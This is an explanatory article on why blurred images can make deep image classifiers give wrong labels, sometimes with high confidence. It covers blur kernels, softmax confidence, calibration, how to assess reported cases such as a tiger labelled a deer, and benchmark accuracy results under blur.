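# Confident misclassification of blurred images by deep networks

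## Blur, image classifiers and what their confidence means

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. A small amount of blur can make it choose the wrong label. In Robust Intelligence's *Avoiding Risk in Computer Vision Models* (2022), a network trained to tell 40 kinds of animal apart labelled a slightly blurred photograph of a napping tiger as a deer. Such a mistake does more harm when the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label, because software that acts on high confidence will accept it.

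### What blur does to the pixels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The small grid of weights is the blur kernel. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, model a blurry photograph as the convolution of a sharp one with such a kernel. For one colour channel, that means

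$$B(x,y)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} k(i,j)\,I(x-i,\,y-j), \qquad \sum_{i}\sum_{j} k(i,j)=1,$$

where $I$ is the sharp image, $B$ the blurred one, and $k(i,j)$ the weight on the pixel $i$ columns and $j$ rows away. The weights sum to one, so an evenly lit area keeps its brightness. This is handy in a test: if the label changes after blurring, an overall darkening of the picture is not the reason.

A single row of pixels shows what blurring removes. Suppose a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ is applied to stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0 (black) and 200 (light grey). A light pixel becomes ½ × 200 = 100. A dark pixel gets ¼ × 200 from each side and also becomes 100, so the stripes turn into flat grey. The same weights turn a broad edge, 0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, into 0, 0, 50, 150, 200, 200, which is a softer edge in the same place. A tiger therefore loses its stripes well before it loses its outline.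 Engineers call this kind of filter low-pass because it lets slow changes across the image through and blocks rapid ones.

Most laboratory tests use a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall away from the centre in a bell shape:

$$k(i,j)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Sigma ($\sigma$) is the width of the bell in pixels, and a larger sigma means a blurrier image. For stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels, a Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast by roughly $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2)$. With a sigma of 2, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, those that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 29%, and those that repeat every 40 pixels keep about 95%. A sigma of 2 looks like mild blur to a person, but in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016), it changed the prediction of one of the tested networks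 from a correct "Persian cat" to "toy poodle".

Camera blur is rarely Gaussian. When a lens is out of focus, the kernel has the shape of the lens opening, typically a disk with equal weights inside and zero outside. The disk grows as the subject moves away from the plane of focus. When the subject or the camera moves during the exposure, the kernel is the path of that movement. Vasiljevic and colleagues simulated steady motion with a straight line of equal weights, one pixel wide, and camera shake with 100 random curved paths.

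All of these kernels average neighbouring pixels, so they remove fine detail and preserve coarse shapes, but the detail they remove depends on the kernel. Horizontal motion blur smears vertical stripes and leaves horizontal ones sharp. Flat kernels can also swap light and dark, which the Gaussian does not do. Averaging the one-pixel stripes above over three adjacent pixels with equal weights changes a light pixel to 67 and a dark one to 133, so the stripes become fainter and reversed. Disk kernels can do this too. Two pictures that look about equally blurry to a person may therefore give the network quite different patterns, and a reported error is hard to reproduce without knowing the type of kernel.

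A blur level is hard to reproduce without the size of the image. Software usually shrinks a photograph before it reaches the network, and the blur shrinks with it. A sigma of 8 on a photograph 3,000 pixels across becomes about 0.7 at 256 pixels, which is almost no blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues therefore resized every image to a common scale before blurring it. They also applied one kernel to the whole frame, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In a real photograph the blur can vary with depth, so if the camera focuses on grass in front of a tiger, the grass stays sharp while the tiger blurs.

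### From pixels to a confidence figure

A deep network passes the image through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function. In the convolutional layers, which do most of the computation in the networks discussed here, this sum is the same sliding weighted sum as in the blur formula. But training sets the weights, and some of them can be negative, so a filter can respond to an edge that a blur kernel would only smooth.

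The last layer produces one raw score for each label, the logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}.$$

The classifier's answer is the label with the largest $p_k$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls that value the classifier's confidence.

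Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $\exp(z_k)$ gives an equivalent form that is easier to reason with:

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\big(-(z_k-z_j)\big)}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A confidence of 91% therefore means that the highest logit is well above the others, not that the image closely resembles the predicted label. Blur can lower every logit and still leave the confidence high if one logit falls less than the rest.

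The network also has to choose from its label set, the list of labels it was built with. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, contrasts ordinary classifiers, whose weights fix the number and meaning of the classes, with models that accept new options at each call. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine giving a meerkat and a house number to a classifier that can only tell apes from bears. Each gets the label "ape" or "bear" because those are the only labels available. An ordinary label set also has no entry for "too blurred to tell", and softmax always divides the full 100% among the entries that exist.

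A classifier can give the same wrong label with very different confidence. An example with three labels and invented logits shows how.

| Image of a tiger | Logits (tiger, deer, dog) | Probabilities (tiger, deer, dog) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 6, 1, 0 | 99%, 0.7%, 0.2% | tiger, 99% |
| Blurred, first case | 1, 4, 1 | 4.5%, 91%, 4.5% | deer, 91% |
| Blurred, second case | 1.0, 1.5, 0.8 | 29%, 48%, 24% | deer, 48% |

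In the first blurred case, the deer logit is 3 higher than both rivals, and the result is a confident error, meaning a wrong label whose confidence is at or above a stated threshold. The threshold matters because this answer counts as a confident error at 90% but not at 95%. In the second case, the deer logit is only 0.5 higher than the tiger logit. The label is still wrong, but its 48% confidence is low enough to be a usable warning, and a system could respond by asking for another photograph. Vasiljevic and colleagues show a real example of this milder error. After a disk blur of radius 8, the correct label for one image dropped from first to sixth place in the list produced by VGG-16, a widely used network, and even the top label had a much lower probability than the correct label had on the sharp image.

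Percentages like these can't be compared directly between classifiers with different label sets. A lead of 3 over each of two rivals gives 91%, but the same lead over 39 rivals, in a classifier with 40 animals, gives only 34%. The lowest confidence the top label can have is one third with three labels and 2.5% with forty. An answer at 48% is weak in the invented example but would be fairly strong in a classifier with a thousand labels.

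Confidence also depends on the overall scale of the logits. Guo and colleagues divide all the logits by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the first blurred case falls from 91% to 69%, but the answer is still "deer" because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. Two networks could therefore agree on the label of every test image but report quite different confidence. The softmax formula does not guarantee that answers given with 91% confidence are right 91 times in 100, so this has to be measured.

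### Calibration, ranking and the change from sharp to blurred

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo and colleagues give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, a classifier is perfectly calibrated when

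$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p\big)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how poorly calibrated a classifier is. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers and, as Brom stresses, gives no information about any single one. This limits what one photograph can prove. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives many answers at 91% confidence will get about 9% of them wrong, and each of those counts as a confident error at a threshold of 90%. A tiger labelled "deer" at 91% could be one of them. To show that the confidence is too high, a tester needs many blurred images with known labels and must find that answers given at around 91% are right noticeably less than 91% of the time.

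Ranking is a separate property, and often a more useful one for catching errors. A confidence score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever their actual values. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction, right or wrong, a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

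Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes because every answer has the same score. Model B is badly calibrated, because its answers at 0.6 are always right and its answers at 0.4 are always wrong. Yet an investor who ignored every answer at 0.4 would never lose money on a wrong prediction. Ignoring those answers reduces coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives an answer, to 40%.

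Confidence scores can also be too high overall and still rank every right answer above every wrong one. For example (the numbers are again invented), a classifier might label 100 blurred photographs and get half of them right, with a confidence of 0.99 on each right answer and 0.90 on each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 94.5% and its accuracy is 50%. At a threshold of 90%, all fifty mistakes count as confident errors, but a cut-off at 0.95 would separate them from the right answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes good ranking as calibration up to a monotonic transformation, meaning that some increasing function will turn correctly ordered scores into correct probabilities. If right and wrong answers have the same scores, as in model A, no rescaling can separate them.

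Finding that a network is overconfident on blurred images does not establish whether its confidence can be used to flag errors. Even if it can, the network may still be overconfident, because its confidence may drop as the blur increases but by less than its accuracy does.

Both properties depend on which images are used in the test. Calibration is formally defined over a particular distribution of images and labels, so a classifier calibrated on one set of photographs may be poorly calibrated on another. A difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is used on is called a distribution shift. Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist interviewed by Davey (2018) in *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, gives the example of a detector trained on daytime images and then used at night. Blur is a similar shift for many classifiers because they were trained on ImageNet, a collection of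 labelled photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Vasiljevic and colleagues note that people tend to upload their better shots.

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish shifts that leave the correct label unchanged from shifts that introduce things outside the label set. Blur is the first kind, since a blurred tiger is still a tiger, so a tester can blur photographs whose labels are already known and count the mistakes. This works until the blur is so strong that nobody could identify the animal, and "tiger" is correct only because the tester remembers the original. Even when the labels still apply, the tester can't rely on the calibration result from the sharp images and has to measure calibration again on the blurred ones, because earlier work cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under distribution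 shift.

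## Judging a reported case: the tiger called a deer

The case involves one photograph of a napping tiger shown to one network. It comes from Robust Intelligence, which sold software for testing AI models and so had good reason to pick a striking example. A single example can show that an error is possible, but not how often it happens. It may not even show that blur caused the error, because establishing the cause depends on details people tend to leave out when they retell a case.

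Sometimes a reported example doesn't come from a test. Davey illustrates Ziebart's day-and-night example by saying the detector might recognise objects 80% of the time by day but only 40% on a rainy night. These figures are illustrative, and the article names no detector or test set behind them. Davey also quotes Ziebart's remark that such a system will continue "to make strong predictions that are just inaccurate", but gives no confidence figure. Both points may well be right, but neither is a measured case. The tiger example is slightly stronger evidence because a network did produce the label.

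These are the questions to put to any such report:

- Which network was it, and on what images did its makers train it?
- Which labels could it choose from, and does the list contain both the right label and the wrong one?
- What kind of kernel blurred the image, how wide was the kernel, and how large was the image at that point?
- What label and what confidence did the network give before the blur, and what did it give after?
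- How many images did someone try before choosing this one?

In the tiger case, we know that the network tells 40 kinds of animal apart and that the blur was slight. But "slight" is a judgement by eye, and a tester can't reproduce the blur without knowing the kernel and the image size. The network's answer for the sharp photograph matters just as much. A sleeping tiger looks unlike most photographs of tigers, so if the network also answered "deer" for the sharp version, the pose was probably the problem and the blur had little to do with it.

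A wrong label also doesn't show how confident the network was. Anyone who cites the tiger as a case of *high* confidence should be able to give the confidence score. Without it, the example shows at most that blur can change a label.

### Checking the label set

The label set is the easiest thing to check, and it can rule out a reported case before anyone runs a network. ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 labels and CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories, both include "tiger" but not "deer". CIFAR-100's ten-category companion, CIFAR-10, has "deer" but no "tiger".

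An ImageNet classifier therefore cannot call a tiger a deer, however blurred the photograph. Its closest labels are ones such as "impala" or "gazelle", which someone might loosely retell as "deer". A CIFAR-10 classifier can answer "deer", but it has no correct label for a tiger (unless one accepts "cat"), so a sharper photograph would not help. A network can get the sharp picture right and the blurred one wrong, as the story implies, only if its list has both labels. The list of 40 animals must include "deer", because the network gave that answer. It presumably includes "tiger" too, since the demonstration would otherwise be pointless, but this needs to be checked.

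The missing label can be a common one. Marcinek (2020) notes in *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention* that ImageNet has no "man" or "people" label. He suspects this is why his saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer, did not highlight people clearly visible in the foreground. If an ImageNet network calls a blurred portrait a piece of clothing, the error probably has more to do with the label list than with the blur.

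Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain why developers usually don't add a "none of the above" label. Their example is a postcode reader that has to output a digit even when someone has squashed a bug across the page. To train the extra label, developers would need examples of everything that might fall under it, including things they can't anticipate. Blur is easier to deal with than the bug. Rudner and Toner say that a change in the images is relatively straightforward to handle when engineers can anticipate it, and anyone can make thousands of blurred training pictures. But a tester who receives a finished network has to work with its existing labels.

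### The Persian cat and the toy poodle

In the best documented case of an ordinary blur error, reported by Dodge and Karam, VGG-16 labeled a Persian cat a "toy poodle" at a blur sigma of 2. Both names are among the network's 1,000 ImageNet labels.

Dodge and Karam also damaged the same photograph in other ways. Random noise with a variance of 50, or about 7 brightness levels per pixel, changed the answer to "chow-chow", another fluffy dog. JPEG compression and reduced contrast left the correct answer, "Persian cat", unchanged. The answer depended on the kind of damage, so it would be a mistake to conclude that VGG-16 generally confuses this cat with a poodle.

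Dodge and Karam don't say whether they blurred their images before or after resizing them, and the order makes a large difference. VGG-16 takes a picture 224 pixels square, and in Marcinek's set-up the software first shrinks a larger photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crops it. If the shorter side was originally 512 pixels, a sigma of 2 applied before shrinking becomes a sigma of 1 afterwards, and much more of the fine detail survives. Someone who tries to repeat the result and gets "Persian cat" could try the other order before doubting the paper.

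The paper does not give the confidence of "toy poodle". For several sample images it prints the softmax probability of the *correct* label, which falls as image quality falls, for every network and every kind of damage. It is tempting to read this as evidence that the network becomes less sure of its answer, but it only shows that the network moves away from the right one. Suppose the right label keeps a probability $q$ and some other label wins with confidence $\hat{p}$. Because the probabilities sum to one,

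$$q<\hat{p}\le 1-q.$$

If the right label still has 40%, the winning label has between 40% and 60%, which is low confidence. If the right label has dropped to 5%, the winning label could have anywhere from 6% to 95%. Heavier blur therefore makes the right label's probability a poorer guide to the network's confidence in the wrong one. The Persian cat case is well documented as an error, but not as a confident one.

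### The retriever and the taxi

Blur can also correct a misclassification. Marcinek gave VGG-16 a photograph whose official label is "golden retriever", and its top five predictions were taxi, school bus, minivan, minibus and pickup. He then used his saliency map to find the part of the picture that mattered most, the dog's head, and applied a Gaussian blur to everything outside it. The top prediction became "golden retriever". "School bus" stayed in second place, followed by three other dog breeds.

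"Taxi" was an understandable answer, because the dog's background was a taxi. ImageNet gives each picture one official label, usually for the dominant object, even when the picture contains several things on ImageNet's list of labels. Researchers therefore often report top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the official label is among the five highest-ranked. This convention can mislead readers of case reports. For example, Marcinek presents a photograph of an ant as another picture that the network got right after he blurred the background. The blur changed the top answer from "nail" to "barn spider", with "ant" second. By the top-five rule the blur corrected the error, but software that uses only the top label would still have been wrong.

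Marcinek found these pictures by searching for images that the network got wrong when sharp and right when he blurred the background. In a set of 7,500 photographs that other researchers had chosen because networks misclassify them, he counted dozens of examples for each of two ways a background can mislead. On that set, top-five accuracy stayed roughly level as the background blur increased and rose slightly at the strongest setting. Top-one accuracy also rose, but by so little that he hesitates to call it a trend. On 7,500 ordinary ImageNet photographs, blurring the background lowered accuracy. Blurring can evidently remove a distraction, but in typical pictures it removes more useful information than misleading information.

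The set of difficult photographs is very probably the one Gizmodo described in a news report. Such a selection can be severe. For dragonflies alone, the researchers downloaded 81,413 images, filtered them to 8,925, let an algorithm shortlist 1,452 and picked 80 by hand, or about one in a thousand of the images downloaded. In one mistake Gizmodo mentions, a network labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence. Nobody had tampered with these photographs. The article attributes the failures to things like weather, framing, partly hidden objects and too much reliance on colour or texture.

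The candle example shows that a network can be wrong with near-total confidence about an unaltered photograph, so high confidence on a blurred picture means little without the answer for the sharp one. Striking examples are also easy to find. Dodge and Karam put 10,000 images at nine blur levels through four networks, which makes 360,000 answers. If only one answer in 10,000 were a confident error, the experiment would still produce 36 of them, enough to make a rare fault look common.

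### Errors that someone computed

Some of the most quoted confident errors come from adversarial examples, not blur. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered by calculation to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the standard one, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the network called the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a person can't see the difference. The network labeled the pattern alone "nematode", with low confidence.

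A simplified network shows why such a small change can do so much. Suppose the logit for "gibbon" were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $z=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and an attacker could change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The best choice is to raise every value whose weight is positive and lower every value whose weight is negative, which increases the logit by

$$\Delta z=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

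VGG-16 takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If a logit were a weighted sum of these values and every weight had a size of 0.0001 (an invented figure), changing each value by one brightness level in the direction that raises the logit would raise it by about 15. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move it by about 0.04. A real network often behaves much like a weighted sum for small changes, though it isn't one, and the attacker can calculate the weights that apply near a given picture.

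Blur changes each pixel by $B-I$, the blurred value minus the original. This change depends on the picture and the kernel but not on the network's weights, so it isn't designed to fool the network. But it can be larger than the change made to the panda, since a light pixel between dark ones can lose half its brightness. We therefore can't use the panda's 99.3% to predict how confident a network will be about a blurred photograph. Dodge and Karam also note that carefully chosen noise is unlikely to occur by chance, whereas a camera, a transmission link or a storage format can degrade any image.

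People are quite likely to confuse the napping tiger with one in a computed error. Wolfram's *Fooling Neural Networks*, a demonstration of the company's programming language, starts with a trained classifier and two images that it classifies with certainty. The programmer puts a new layer in front of the network and stores the tiger's pixels in it as adjustable numbers. Training then changes only those numbers to push the output towards "cockroach". After 256 rounds, the picture still looks like the same tiger to a person, but the network classifies it as a cockroach with 83% probability.

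Wolfram describes the changes to the image as small and of high spatial frequency, meaning that they vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, and reports that blurring quickly removes the error rather than causing it. This is plausible, since a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 1 pixel reduces the contrast of a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels to under 1% of its original value. The computer scientist Fuxin Li and his team similarly found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square was almost enough to recover most of their altered images (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*). However, they tested only one type of alteration. An attacker who expected the blur could account for it when calculating the changes, since blurring is just another weighted sum.

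A tester who has the image file can use this difference, with care. If a slight extra blur corrects a wrong label, the image may contain a computed pattern. But blurring the background also corrected the label for Marcinek's retriever, which had no such pattern. The tester can also try a second network. Wolfram's altered tiger did not fool the network behind the company's own ImageIdentify function, while blur made all four of Dodge and Karam's networks less accurate. If both networks label the image "deer", an ordinary cause, such as the blur or the pose, becomes much more likely, though tampering is still possible because some computed alterations fool several networks.

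## Measuring how accuracy falls as blur increases

To find out how often blur causes mistakes like the toy poodle, a tester blurs many labelled photographs and counts the wrong answers at each strength of blur. The steps are:

1. Gather labelled photographs that nobody used to train the network.
2. Resize them all to one fixed size, preferably the size the network takes in, before blurring anything.
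3. Blur copies with at least two kinds of kernel, each at several strengths from barely visible to severe.
4. Run the network on the sharp photographs too, with the same resizing and cropping.
5. Report the accuracy for each kernel at each strength, next to the accuracy on the sharp photographs.

The sharp photographs are the control. Comparing each one with its blurred copy also gives more information than the drop in accuracy does. Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 sharp photographs right and 600 of the blurred copies. Blur might have spoiled 230 right answers and corrected 30 wrong ones, as it did for Marcinek's retriever. If $b$ is the number spoiled, $c$ the number corrected and $n$ the number of photographs, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

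$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

The standard error of the drop is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true drop is probably between 17 and 23 points. With only 100 photographs and the same proportions, the range would be 11 to 29 points.

The accuracy at each blur strength matters because accuracy often falls unevenly, and an average over all strengths would hide the point at which the network becomes unreliable. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested networks on images of single cells 40 pixels across. Accuracy barely changed up to a sigma of 0.4 but fell quickly once sigma reached 0.8.

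### Two early tests

In a 2016 test, Dodge and Karam blurred ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using a sigma of 1 to 9. Their four networks ranged from a version of AlexNet, an early design with five convolutional layers, to the deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All four lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting fell below about 10 out of 100. VGG-16 held up best, but it was still sensitive to blur.

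Dodge and Karam published these results as curves without a table of values, so their test is better evidence for the direction of the accuracy loss than for its exact size. They also cut each Gaussian kernel off at a total width of four sigma, which makes the actual blur about 12% narrower than the stated sigma. A wider window would give slightly more blur at the same setting.

Vasiljevic and colleagues did publish a table. They tested VGG-16 on ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers keep out of training. They resized each one until its shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred it, and resized it again to the scale at which VGG-16 would process it. The network takes in squares of 224 pixels, so at the larger scales they averaged its output over many overlapping squares. These are some of the top-five accuracies:

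| Blur applied at 384 pixels | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.07% | 90.88% | 90.76% |
| Defocus, radius 2 | 74.83% | 88.06% | 85.43% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 68.48% | 81.48% | 66.86% |
| Defocus, radius 6 | 61.03% | 72.69% | 40.64% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 53.34% | 60.97% | 22.52% |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 70.73% | 83.32% | 71.50% |
| Camera shake | 58.91% | 69.02% | 44.77% |
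| Gaussian, sigma 4 | 56.34% | 62.38% | 19.76% |
| Gaussian, sigma 8 | 30.15% | 17.39% | 3.41% |

At scale 256, accuracy fell by about 9 points at defocus radius 4 and by 30 points at radius 8. Top-one accuracy would have been lower.

The defocus blur of radius 8 and the Gaussian blur of sigma 4 reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount at scale 256. Their equal spread helps explain this. A disk of radius $r$ spreads light with a standard deviation of $r/2$ in each direction, so a radius of 8 corresponds to a sigma of 4. Testers can use this rule to choose comparable strengths for the two kernels. The eight-pixel motion blur reduced accuracy much less, probably because it smears the picture in only one direction. For camera shake, each photograph received one of the 100 random paths and kept it in every run, so differences between settings could not come from different draws of paths.

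### How resizing changes the blur

The figures at scale 512 show the main trap in this kind of test. The same radius-8 blur that left 60.97% at scale 256 left only 22.52% at scale 512. The larger scale was harmless in itself, since VGG-16 did almost equally well on sharp photographs at both. But enlarging a blurred picture enlarges the blur too. If someone blurs a picture when its side is $s_{\text{blur}}$ pixels long and then resizes that side to $s_{\text{in}}$, the sigma that reaches the network is

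$$\sigma_{\text{in}}=\sigma\cdot\frac{s_{\text{in}}}{s_{\text{blur}}},$$

and the same rule holds for a disk's radius. The radius of 8 therefore became 5.3 pixels at scale 256 and 10.7 at scale 512.

Other results in the table support this explanation. A radius of 4 at scale 512 also reaches the network as 5.3 pixels, and it left accuracy at 66.86%, close to the 60.97% for a radius of 8 at scale 256. A radius of 2 at scale 512 and a radius of 4 at scale 256 both reach the network as 2.7 pixels, and they left accuracy at 85.43% and 81.48%. Blur width in the network's input pixels predicts accuracy much better than the radius stated in the test.

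The network loses accuracy at scale 512 because enlarging a picture spreads its detail over more pixels than the filters were trained to handle, not because any detail is lost. Shrinking can help for the same reason. At the heaviest blur, a Gaussian with a sigma of 8, VGG-16 did better at scale 128 (30.15%) than at 256 (17.39%), although the smaller scale lowered its accuracy in all the other rows. A setting chosen for sharp pictures can work poorly on blurred ones. Averaging the outputs from scales 256 and 512, as VGG-16's developers recommended, gave the best result on sharp photographs, 92.17%, but only 51.40% at defocus radius 8.

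The opposite mistake is to blur a large photograph slightly, shrink it, which removes most of the blur, and then conclude that the network is robust. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, measured how much the order matters by applying the same sigmas either before or after shrinking. Their networks had to tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones in 194 photographs, up to 640 pixels long before shrinking and 224 pixels square afterwards. On sharp photographs, the best network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had a macro-F1 of 0.892, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. Blurring with a sigma of 4 reduced this to 0.756 when done before shrinking and to 0.598 when done afterwards.

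The formula accounts for most of that gap. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a sigma of 4 shrinks to between 1.4 and 1.9 pixels, depending on the direction. ResNet-50, another of their networks, scored 0.715 with this blur applied before shrinking and 0.712 with a sigma of 2 applied after. The study of cell pictures also found only modest differences between the two orders when the blur strengths were on the same scale. A tester can therefore blur before or after resizing, but has to report the blur's strength in pixels of the network's input. Saving and inspecting a few of the resized pictures is a good way to catch mistakes.

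The same sigma blurs a small picture more, relative to its size, than a large one. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After training only on sharp pictures, it classified about 93% of sharp pictures correctly but only about 20% at a sigma of 2, where guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, so a sigma of 2 is as wide, relative to the picture, as a sigma of 14 at 224 pixels. That is a much stronger blur than the sigma of 4 at which VGG-16 scored far higher. At a sigma of 2, stripes that repeat four times across a CIFAR-10 picture lose about 70% of their contrast.

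### ImageNet-C

Researchers can avoid many of these choices by using a shared set of blurred pictures. The most common is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It contains ImageNet's validation photographs corrupted in 15 ways, at five severities each. Four of the 15 corruptions are blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the subject. Researchers can use a separate Gaussian blur during development. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a network trained on those will look more robust than it is.

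Published ImageNet-C scores are easy to misread. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the standard score divides a network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same pictures. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the share of wrong top labels at severity $s$, the Corruption Error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

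ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 75% for defocus blur. That means it makes three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet, not that it gets 75% of the pictures wrong. To recover ordinary accuracies, one needs AlexNet's average error rates, which *VITA* (2022), a paper on a training method, lists for each corruption. Multiplying the two gives these top-one accuracies, averaged over the five severities and correct to about half a point:

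| Network | Sharp | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 27.0% | 19.1% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 38.7% | 36.2% |

ResNet-50 is the most accurate of the three under every type of blur, but it is also the most accurate on unblurred images. Under defocus blur it loses about 38 points, nearly the same as AlexNet, and under glass blur it loses 50 points to AlexNet's 39. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise concluded from all 15 corruptions together that the newer networks were more accurate on damaged pictures mainly because they were more accurate in general. The remaining accuracy matters most when choosing a network for blurry pictures, while the size of the drop is more useful for deciding whether a new design copes better with blur itself.

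ImageNet-C has limits as a test of blur. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that the benchmark's motion blur follows only straight lines, which leaves out the curved paths of a shaking hand. The highest severity can also be too strong for a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), which tested noise, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object, and the same objection applies to blur that nobody could see through. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide separate editions for different picture sizes, and a tester should use the one that fits the network. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) used the small edition because shrinking the standard pictures could have changed the damage.

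### Results for newer models

AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 date from before 2017, and some later models lose much less accuracy to blur. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two large models, CLIP and DINOv2, each of which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, and it can classify a picture by finding the label whose text has the closest embedding. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures without labels, so Liu and colleagues added a single trained layer to turn its embeddings into labels.

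On ImageNet, defocus blur lowered CLIP's accuracy from 68.4% to 60.1% and DINOv2's from 86.6% to 82.2%. Glass blur lowered CLIP's to 59.0% and DINOv2's to 82.9%. These drops of 4 to 9 points are far smaller than ResNet-50's. However, Liu and colleagues averaged over their own range of blur strengths, which may be milder than ImageNet-C's, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement over ResNet-50 comes from the models rather than from weaker blur. CLIP came out in 2021 and DINOv2 in 2023, so neither is among the newest models.

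A small drop in accuracy can mean many more mistakes. On Food101, a collection of food photographs in 101 categories, defocus blur lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 94.1% to 87.0%. Its error rate more than doubled, from 5.9% to 13.0%, and CLIP's rose from 8.0% to 18.3% on the same pictures. Someone who has to check the wrong answers by hand would notice the extra mistakes more than the seven or ten points of lost accuracy.

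Liu and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the damage moved the embeddings further apart. They fitted that line on half of their pictures and used it to predict the accuracy on the other half, with small errors. A tester with only a few hundred labelled pictures could fit such a line and estimate the drop in accuracy on a much larger unlabelled set, provided the unlabelled pictures are similar.

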